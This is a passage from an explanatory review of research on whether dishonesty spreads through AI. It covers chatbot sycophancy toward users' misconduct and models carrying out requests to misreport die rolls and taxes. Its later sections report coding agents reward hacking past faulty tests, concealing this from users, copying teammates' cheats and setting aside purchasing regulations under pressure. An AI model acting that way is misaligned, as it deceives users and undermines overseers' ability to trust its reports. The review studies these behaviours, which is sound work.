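That gap is less reliable than it looks. The score becomes extreme when someone's first answer is already close to 416. A person who went from 400 hours down to 300 would score −6.25, enough to lower the average of a group of 87 by about 0.07. Scores varied almost three times as much in the algorithm group, and the gap between the groups was only just significant. It fell just short of significance after the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI. In a second experiment, 172 students chose how far to walk for charity. Scores varied less and the gap was smaller, with 0.64 for the human supervisor and 0.45 for the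 AI.

Xu and colleagues found that people worried less about how an AI supervisor would judge them, and that this helped explain the lower compliance. Compliance rose when the AI seemed more human. This fits the usual account of injunctive norms, in which a boss has less power to make people behave well or badly if they care less about the boss's disapproval.

This may also explain why the coin experiment found no difference. Neither ChatGPT nor the other website user could judge or reward the participants, so the human had no advantage over ChatGPT. In the die-roll experiments, the advice to lie also came without authority, and following it earned people money. People may accept an excuse to lie equally readily from anyone, while their response to an order depends more on who gives it. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same encouragement to lie as advice to some people and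 as an order to others.

Only one of these supervisor studies, by Lanz and colleagues, is about wrongdoing, and unethical instructions don't necessarily involve lying. The other study is about volunteering and charity.

### Do people hold an AI to the same norms?

Goerg and colleagues found that a bad example seems to spread more readily to situations with similar norms. If people think an AI follows its own rules, they may not draw any lesson from how it behaves.

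In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate 11 ways of splitting £10 between two people. In one version, a person decided how much to give away, and in the other, a language model decided on that person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their private opinion.

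People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice whether a person or a language model had made it. But they rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a language model had made them. Ratings generally dropped more for selfish splits than for generous ones, by up to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. So people seem to apply the same standard to language models but judge them somewhat more harshly. If this is also true of lying, an AI's lies should give people less of an excuse to lie than another person's would.

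However, people also marked the language model down by 0.20 for splitting the money equally. They may simply dislike it when someone hands such a decision to a machine. A second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, is consistent with this. Participants rated how appropriate it was to reject an offer when doing so left both sides with nothing. They found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from a language model than from a person, but saw no clear difference for stingy offers. If they had objected specifically to selfish machines, the difference should have appeared for stingy offers instead. These experiments concern fairness, and the participants only rated other people's choices.

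### Watching an AI misbehave

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people follow an AI's bad example by showing them an AI cheating and then giving them the same temptation. Researchers could easily adapt the experiments in which observers saw whether an earlier participant had lied about a die roll.

Two robot studies come close to answering this question, but they examined how people saw the robot and didn't test whether people went on to cheat. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, 80 people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, in the control condition, just stretched its hand. All three violations provoked strong emotional reactions, but only cheating made people talk to the robot more. *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception* describes a competitive scavenger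 hunt in which a robot broke norms, for example by cheating. In both studies the players were the robot's opponents, so if they had cheated after losing to a cheating robot, it might have been out of revenge rather than imitation.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* asked people about deceptive robots in imaginary situations. When a robot had hidden one of its abilities, 85% of participants thought that others were also deceiving people, often whoever had programmed or directed it. With two other kinds of deception, about 75% held the robot alone responsible. Onlookers can therefore learn something about people from an AI's misconduct, if they think a company designed or tolerated it. But what they learn about the company's standards may not affect what they expect of their classmates or colleagues.

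An AI's misconduct might also encourage dishonesty even if nobody copies it. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung, Longoni and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with 2,425 participants. Participants given an unfair share of money by an AI were later less likely to pay to punish an unfair person than participants given one by a human. They blamed the AI less, which seems to have weakened their wish to punish injustice in general. If the same happens with cheating, people who get used to dishonest AI could become more tolerant of dishonest humans. However, the difference may arise because unfair treatment by a person makes people keener to punish, not because unfair treatment by an AI makes them less keen. The experiments also tested unfairness rather than dishonesty, and the participants were victims, not onlookers.

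A 2021 review by Köbis and colleagues cites evidence that machine role models may influence children more than adults, even in how children judge moral transgressions.

Finally, an AI's behaviour can mislead people about norms if they mistake it for human behaviour. Köbis and colleagues give the example of traders who imitate manipulative strategies without realising that algorithms are behind them. Such mistakes are easy to make online, and readers of the GPT-J advice could not tell it from human advice. Someone who reads fifty comments in which the writer admits to padding expense claims may well conclude that most people do it, even if a single program wrote all fifty.

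## How often do AI models help with or excuse rule-breaking?

AI models often excuse conduct that people condemn, and in experiments, models from 2023 and 2024 carried out most requests to cheat. Much less is known about how often people ask for such help in everyday life. Outside the laboratory, the effect of AI advice on honesty depends partly on how often chatbots encourage cheating without being trained to.

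Suppose an employee asks a chatbot about adding a made-up taxi ride to an expense claim. The chatbot could refuse to help or advise against it. It could excuse the idea, for example by saying that the company underpays its staff anyway. Or it could write the false receipt, which is delegation. A chatbot can excuse the lie without helping, or help without excusing it, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

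### Siding with the user

Researchers study AI models' excuses for users' behavior as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The best-known measurements are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

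Most of these quarrels have little to do with lying. A second set of 6,560 statements is more relevant because it describes harmful acts in 20 categories, including deception. In one statement, the writer considers pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. On average, the models endorsed 47% of these statements.

That doesn't mean that the models approved of almost half of the harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues calculated the rate as

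endorsements / (endorsements + disapprovals),

which leaves out every reply that did neither. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies took a side. If 47% of those were endorsements, the model explicitly endorsed about 670 acts, or roughly one in ten. The other replies weren't necessarily harmless, since a chatbot can give practical tips without commenting on the plan, and users may take that as approval.

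The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is also easy to misread. It seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, because the human figure for the Reddit posts was 0% and a percentage increase over zero is impossible. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The 0% results from how the researchers chose the Reddit posts. It reflects the verdict of a whole community, and a single friend would sometimes have disagreed. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead.

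### Less willing to apologise

In two further experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set to either endorse or criticise their actions. The 2025 preprint included the chatbot experiment but only one of the two imagined-dispute experiments.

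People whose conduct the AI had endorsed were less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones, where the gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half apologised or admitted fault after an endorsement, compared with 75% after criticism.

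Nobody in these experiments received a neutral reply, so some of the gap may have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise. The figures can't show how people would have felt if they had asked no one. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The experiments also measured only whether people would make amends for past conduct. Someone who feels justified about an old lie may tell another more readily, but that would need a separate test.

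Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. A developer that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally make the models more sycophantic.

Sycophantic language doesn't always lead to worse decisions, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that an ordinary, measurably sycophantic model made people's choices more accurate and more alike, on average, across a broad set of tasks. Making the model more sycophantic caused people's choices to converge less. The paper says the results could differ for questions closer to people's identity. Whether one has behaved badly is plausibly one of those questions.

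### Do newer models still do it?

Newer models still often side with users. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on posts from the same Reddit forum. They sent each post through both the public app and the developer interface.

The chatbots were usually more sycophantic in their apps than through their developer interfaces. Combining all their measures, Klem and Peters found sycophancy in 82% of cases in ChatGPT's app, compared with 64% through its developer interface. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app (61%) than through its developer interface (68%). Nearly all research on sycophancy uses the developer interface, so it may understate how much sycophancy most people encounter.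 The difference may arise because the apps add instructions to be warm and supportive, but the study could not determine the cause.

These totals include replies that only sympathise with users or soften a criticism, which can be good manners. A stricter test presents the same conflict from both sides. In one pair, the first prompt is from a 15-year-old who is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the second is from the mother, who asks whether she was wrong to do so. DeepSeek told both sides they were not in the wrong in 82% of such pairs through the developer interface and in 43% in the app. ChatGPT did so 24 percentage points more often in its app than through its developer interface.

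Even this test may count some fair answers as sycophantic. The models had to choose between "at fault" and "not at fault", so they could only answer that nobody had done wrong by clearing both sides. The two versions can also differ in substance. For example, the mother calls her evening "much-needed", which the teenager does not mention.

Models can often identify misconduct that they don't criticise in conversation. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' separate judgments of users' conduct, including those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with their replies to the users themselves. When the models separately judged that a user had acted wrongly, they often left this out of the reply, so teaching them more about right and wrong would not fix the problem.

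*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios about sycophancy. Another AI model played a user who pressed for agreement over five messages. In one example, a user who is anxious about a performance review wants to justify manipulating test data. A conversation counted as a failure if the model gave in, flattered the user or recommended something the evidence did not support. Failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. Of the failures that the researchers' automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply.

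Those rates are higher than ordinary users should expect, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also drafted two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. But the timing of the failures matters for dishonesty, because someone who wants permission to cheat is unlikely to accept the first refusal. A test that stops after one reply would miss most of the excuses such a person could get.

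It is unclear whether sycophancy is growing. Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that Stanford researchers found sycophancy has increased, although nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappear, on average 16 months after a paper first describes them. But Anthropic's usage data show that the company reduced sycophancy between versions of its model.

### Telling a machine to cheat

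Excuses matter most to people who are still undecided about cheating, while people who want to cheat can have a machine do it for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of delegation, with more than 8,000 participants.

In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totaled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. The researchers knew the true rolls and could identify each liar, which may be why people were so honest when they did the reporting themselves.

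The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the die rolls themselves or to use one of three simple programs, none of which was a language model. One program followed explicit rules, so a participant who wanted to cheat had to tell it, for example, to report a six whenever the die showed a one. Another learned from examples, and participants chose whether to train it on honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports. The third had a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

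| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| By giving explicit rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | 12–16% |

In a second study, of 801 people, participants chose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever program they had, and those who delegated were about as honest as in the first study.

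The drop to 12–16% is partly due to the researchers counting people as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Someone who picked one of the seven settings at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. Participants did not choose at random, since between a third and a half of the dishonest ones asked for maximum profit. But some people may have moved the dial a notch away from accuracy without thinking of it as lying, whereas someone typing a six instead of a three would likely notice. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. So the dial did increase dishonesty, but the fall from 95% to 12–16% probably overstates the effect.

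### Moral distance

Participants gave their instructions before the machine had done anything dishonest for them to copy, so this is not contagion. The conditions differed in how plainly participants had to ask for a lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and feel less responsible for them. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, calls this "a convenient moral distance" in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

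Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though, because people who had to spell out their rules still cheated more than people who reported by themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Having something else make the report seems to distance people from the cheating, even when their instructions are explicit.

One supplementary experiment comes closer to testing whether dishonesty spreads. Participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But the experiment can't show whether seeing these records made otherwise honest people want to cheat, or only helped people who already wanted to cheat find the right agent. In 2026, AI developers publicly disclosed dishonest acts by their own models. The effect of these examples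 on readers needs a separate test.

### Would a person have refused?

To compare machine and human helpers, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both in ordinary language. Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as requests for some cheating, with no clear sign that they requested more cheating from machines than from humans. The researchers then gave the instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by following them.

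The human agents complied with 42% of requests for full cheating and GPT-4 with 93%. Many of the people reported honestly instead, although it cost them the bonus. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the requests meant for people, and vice versa. The difference remained, so it did not come from the wording of the requests.

A further experiment replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross, so cheating now cost a charity money. Human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. Participants did ask for slightly more cheating from the machines here. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

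High compliance increases the amount of cheating even if it makes nobody less honest. If 100 people asked for full cheating on the die-roll task, human agents would carry out about 42 of the requests and GPT-4 about 93. Machines also make delegation cheap and easy, so people may delegate more often. However, 74% of participants in both experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

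### Can a warning stop the model?

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. They wrote three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances". They put each message either in the system prompt, where a developer gives a model its standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request.

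Without any message, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of requests to cheat fully at dice, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. GPT-4's figure differs from the earlier 93% because this test used a different sample of instructions. When any of the messages was added, GPT-4 refused most requests. The other three models still complied with most requests unless the ban came at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, messages other than the ban also led to mostly honest reports when they came at the end of the request, except with Llama.

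A ban on misreporting dice is of little use to developers, because they can't foresee every way of cheating and would have to add a ban for each one to users' own messages. A general message in the system prompt would be far more practical, but in the die-roll task it changed most of GPT-4's answers, while the other models still mostly complied with requests to cheat.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so their compliance rates are not a reliable guide to those of current models. Köbis and colleagues noticed that the newer models were harder to correct than GPT-4, and suggested that developers may have optimised them more to please users. But three newer models and one older one are too few to establish a trend.

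Later models seem to respond better to general instructions, at least in conversation. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt that put accuracy first, sycophantic failures fell from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Failures fell clearly for all eight models. But the models also ignored or misdescribed users' feelings more often. A prompt that also asked for warmth avoided this problem in the four models tested and still cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, but the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. Giving current models the original die and tax instructions would be a more direct test, because disagreeing with a user who wants agreement is different from refusing to falsify a report.

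### What people ask chatbots in real life

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives some idea of how often ordinary users receive unwarranted approval. The company sampled a million Claude chats from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance chats, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

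The sycophancy rate was 18% when users objected to an answer and 9% when they did not. Like the FIGS results, this suggests that people looking for an excuse are more likely than the average user to get one. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations that included this kind of pressure from users. When given the beginnings of real chats in which older models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationships as Opus 4.6. Other changes between the two versions may also have contributed.

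These data don't measure how often people want help with cheating. Anthropic counted questions such as "Should I…?", so the guidance chats could include a student who asks whether to copy an essay, but not one who simply asks Claude to write an essay. Ethics was one of the nine topics, but not every ethics question involves a plan to break rules, and some career questions may well involve one. The 9% includes praise for an expensive purchase or for quitting a job without a plan, so it doesn't measure how often Claude approved of dishonesty.

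The sample also covers only Claude users, who don't represent the public. People who expect Claude to refuse may go to another chatbot or never ask, so even a perfect count of dishonest requests to Claude could be too low for chatbots in general. Because the sample includes only one chat per user, someone who asks for fake receipts every week counts no more than someone who asked once. The grader was itself a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the models it graded, although Anthropic checked a small number of its verdicts by hand. Anthropic also has no record of what users did after the chat, such as whether an employee who received an excuse for a false expense claim submitted the claim.

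## Do AI models pick up cheating from one another and from users?

In experiments, AI agents pick up cheating from one another, though some models do so almost every time and others never do. There is weaker evidence that training, including training on user feedback, can also make models less honest.

Agents suit such experiments well because researchers can assign their teammates at random, whereas students choose their own friends. Researchers can also give every agent exactly the same message, start each one with no memory of earlier trials, run thousands of trials and read what the agents write. The results are not evidence of how people behave, however.

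Most of these experiments use programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Instructions describe what a program should do, and a set of tests checks it, but one test is faulty and requires an answer that contradicts the instructions. An agent can submit correct code, fail that test and report the fault, or it can pass the test by forbidden means. Passing it that way is a form of reward hacking, which means passing an automated check without doing the task it was meant to test.

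Whether this is also dishonest depends on what the agent tells its user. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, had five models work alone on 20 such tasks. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts. Those three models noted the contradiction in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly told the user about it only 27% of the time. Leaving it out would mislead a user who assumed that passing code was correct. Some of the cheating may have come from unclear instructions, though. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

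### One accepted cheat

The largest study of contagion among agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents used one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests in any way and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated.

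Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that worked in rounds. Each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't, so honest code got the "rejected" label.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and weren't given it. The first cheating therefore came from how the task described success rather than from copying examples.

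Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap probably exaggerates the teammate's influence, because agents saw whatever their teammates happened to submit. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and a team given one would produce more cheats in every round even if nobody read the record.

Experiments in which Vaid decided what the record contained are safer to rely on. In one of these, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when the record showed no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it showed one. A single example also had a very large effect on two other OpenAI models that started lower. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated without the example and 86% with it, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%.

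Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid tested no other Anthropic models, so the result may not apply to them.

### Rejections and warnings

Rejecting a cheat does not stop other agents from using it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and of the agents that then saw it, 34% cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

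Warnings from honest teammates worked better, if they came early enough. These were chat messages that named the faulty test and restated the rule. In one experiment, the record contained the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, while 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two.

Labeling the teammate's cheat "accepted" in the record undid most of this protection. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat had this label, compared with 20% when it had no label. The location of the honest agent's objection also mattered. A note in the record above the honest agent's own code made almost no difference, with 78 of 84 agents cheating instead of 81. The cheater's messages recommending the cheat also had no effect.

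### New problems and large networks

Agents that have cheated once may cheat again on other problems. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But each agent's first solution was still in the conversation, so the agents may have been continuing their own cheating rather than following the teammate's example again. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

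Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours over several rounds. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

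Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. As in the teams, shared conditions could explain part of this gap, but a separate experiment makes it unlikely that they explain all of it. When agents in teams of 7 or 256 saw an empty record, only 2 of 314 cheated. Copying wasn't the only cause, however, because 14% of agents cheated when they had seen six honest teammates fail the faulty test and had seen no cheating.

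When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating had spread widely on the first problem, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure makes agents generally dishonest.

### A teammate who only talks

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found a much smaller effect. The researchers randomly assigned 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth whose behaviour was scripted. Every agent had a different impossible task, so there was no code to copy. The researchers' instructions told the agent that this was its fourth attempt and that the team lead had criticised the first three.

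After every agent had run its tests once, the scripted teammate did one of three things. In some teams it wrote that its own test had been wrong too, that it had made the test pass anyway, and that "everyone does it with these broken suites". In others it wrote that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest it wrote nothing. The agents saw a notice that a message was waiting but had to open the chat to read it.

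Overall, 62.9% of agents cheated with a silent teammate, 66.2% with one that admitted cheating and 55.7% with an honest one. Both differences were statistically significant once the analysis compared agents on the same model and the same task. The averages hide very different models, as the percentages of agents that cheated show:

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
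|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |

The cheating teammate raised the average by 3.3 percentage points, and 2.9 of those points came from DeepSeek, which rose by 20 points. DeepSeek also accounts for about two thirds of the honest teammate's effect. The study therefore shows that a remark can strongly influence one model, DeepSeek, and offers weaker evidence of the same for a second, Qwen.

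Some of the null results occurred because the model had acted before the teammate's message could influence it. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had made the faulty test pass before the teammate posted anything, and it never opened the chat. Kimi had done so in 68% of cases, and DeepSeek and Qwen in 20%. The two Claude models read the teammate's admission more than 90% of the time. They didn't cheat, and in most of their final reports they told the user what the teammate had done. No other model did that in more than a fifth of its reports.

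Some agents picked up the teammate's excuse as well as its cheating. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal or common practice after the teammate's admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. One DeepSeek agent told the user that it was "following the team's established practice".

Comparing only the cheaters could mislead, because the admission also changed which agents cheated. Across all agents, the rate of claims of normality rose from about 2% to 9%. The admission added 14 cheaters and 29 of these claims, so the extra cheaters can't account for all the extra claims. The claims were hard to code consistently, but a human coder who checked a sample without knowing the conditions found a similar difference.

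### Why the two studies differ so much

A teammate's example had a far larger effect in Vaid's experiments than in the other study. The most obvious reason is that Vaid's agents could read working code for the problem they were solving, while the agents in the other study read one remark about a different task.

The second reason is how much room the models' cheating rates had to change. Vaid ran most trials on a model that rarely cheated alone, so its rate could rise a lot. In the other study, with a silent teammate, four of the seven models either never cheated or always did. One of the other three had usually cheated before the message arrived.

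The two studies also gave their agents different instructions. Ozer and colleagues told every agent that "the task is accepted when all tests" pass, which is close to the sentence that led many of Vaid's lone agents to cheat. Even agents with a silent teammate had therefore already received much of the encouragement that an accepted cheat provides. Ozer and colleagues also forbade only one way of passing the faulty test, changing the test file, whereas Vaid forbade any bypass. GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior depended heavily on the setting. It cheated in every trial by Ozer and colleagues, whatever the teammate did, but in Vaid's experiments it cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

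### Permission or technique?

An accepted cheat could spread because it suggests that cheating is allowed, or because it shows others how to cheat. Knowing how hardly matters in die-roll experiments with people, but working code can help an AI agent a great deal.

Vaid argues that agents copy cheating mainly because they take it to be permitted. The odds that agents would copy the same cheat were about 22 times higher when the record labelled it "accepted" than when it was marked as rejected, had its acceptance reversed or had no label. Agents often said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted, though a model's written reasoning can omit the real cause. Vaid also examined the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 was working alone and 1 was being told that cheating was permitted, agents scored 0.49 when they saw the accepted cheat and 0.35 when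 they saw it without labels.

But an "accepted" label both suggests that the team tolerates the cheat and confirms that the code passes the tests. Agents might ignore a rejected cheat simply because it doesn't seem to work.

One experiment comes closer to separating the effect of permission from the effect of technique. Some agents saw a cheat marked as accepted, followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised. These agents still had reason to think the code would pass, but no longer had reason to think it was allowed. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. In the separate experiment with no cheat in the record, 44% of agents on the same model cheated. Permission therefore seems to have added about 28 percentage points and technique about 24. This split is rough because the two experiments differed in other ways and the audit line also mentioned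 a penalty.

Other results suggest that agents cheat partly because they learn how. When the record presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's, so most evidently didn't need a teammate's example. But learning a technique had a limited effect on lone agents. When they were given a working cheat without being told its source, the number that cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60.

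Permission explains the results of the study by Ozer and colleagues better than technique does. The remark described in general terms how the teammate had made the test pass, but 78% of DeepSeek agents found a way to cheat without it, so they almost certainly didn't need to be told how. The rise in claims that cheating was normal also supports this explanation. Permission probably matters most for models that can already work out how to cheat, and technique for those that can't. A better test would compare agents given only working code, only approval, both or neither.

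### Does it matter whether the cheat is punished?

The human experiments left this question open. A study of AI agents comes closer to answering it, although it was about open rule-breaking rather than deception. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and the suppliers with the right certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers counted choosing any certified supplier as compliance.

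News that a peer had been fined made some models much more likely to comply. When the fine was small and an audit unlikely, this news raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rate from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%.

News that a peer had escaped an audit had less effect. It clearly reduced compliance in only two of the 12 models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok. One reason may be that compliance in some of the other models was already too low to fall much further. The study also ran at most 25 trials per model in each condition, so it could easily have missed moderate effects.

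Users could push the same agents into breaking the rule. The most effective method was for an employee to say that the purchase was urgent and the fine was small, after which no model followed the rule more than 9% of the time. Saying that others broke the rule, or got away with it, worked moderately well on some models but never as well as urgency. The agents rarely hid what they were doing. In 96% of violations they mentioned the regulation, usually while explaining why they were setting it aside.

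### Chains of agents

In most of Vaid's experiments, the cheat passed directly from one agent's work to another's. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheating could continue after the original cheater was gone. They took passing code from small open models that had learned to cheat during training and gave it to 14 other models as examples. The examples came from other tasks, so the new agents had to adapt the method.

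Some of the strongest models readily copied cheats. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in up to 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in up to 77%, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. This reverses the order in Vaid's results, where the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model did not. The model versions differ between the two sets of results, and Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, so newer Claude models may be more resistant. Agents also copied a cheat far more often when it looked like routine supporting code than when it had no apparent connection to the task.

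A model that rarely copies cheating at first may still do so under pressure. Given the same source of examples, GPT-5.5 cheated in up to a quarter of the cases where it failed its first attempt and could try again after seeing the errors. Cheating also spread when one of the dishonest models wrote only plans, with no code, for others to carry out. Every model tested produced some cheats under that planner, but almost no cheats occurred under an honest one.

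Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should grow along a chain. Suppose that a small share x of the passing programs are cheats and that each agent sees k programs picked at random. The chance that an agent sees one cheat is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing one, and u the chance that an agent solves the task honestly after seeing none. About kxθ of the next agents cheat, and about u succeed honestly, so cheats make up about

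kθx/u

of the next set of passing programs. The share of cheats grows if R = kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose agents see five programs and cheat 10% of the time after seeing one cheat. If they can solve 80% of tasks honestly, R is about 0.6 and cheating dies out, but if they can solve only 30%, R is about 1.7 and cheating spreads. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest programs to dilute it. The formula applies only while cheats are rare, and it assumes that no agent cheats without seeing an example, although agents in Vaid's teams did.

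In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. As the code passed between agents in the Gemini chains, comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive. An excuse can therefore build up over several steps without any single agent writing all of it.

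Ideas can spread between agents in much the same way. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals and beliefs that agents passed on in ordinary messages and saved in files, so they persisted after the agents' working memory was cleared. They did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about such ideas, which fits Vaid's finding that early warnings help.

Outside programming, the evidence is more mixed. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had four models play games in which players could cooperate or exploit one another, and gave them a personality questionnaire before and after. Llama 3.3's score for Machiavellianism rose by 36 percentage points after games against a malicious opponent and a kind one, compared with 6 after games against ordinary opponents. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by 25 points, compared with 14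 against ordinary opponents. But gpt-oss-120b's score hardly changed, and Qwen2.5's fell after both kinds of games. A questionnaire also doesn't show whether a model would cheat.

### Learning to cheat in training

The effects of a teammate's example may end when the conversation ends or someone deletes the shared file. But training changes the model itself, so dishonesty learned that way can appear in every later conversation.

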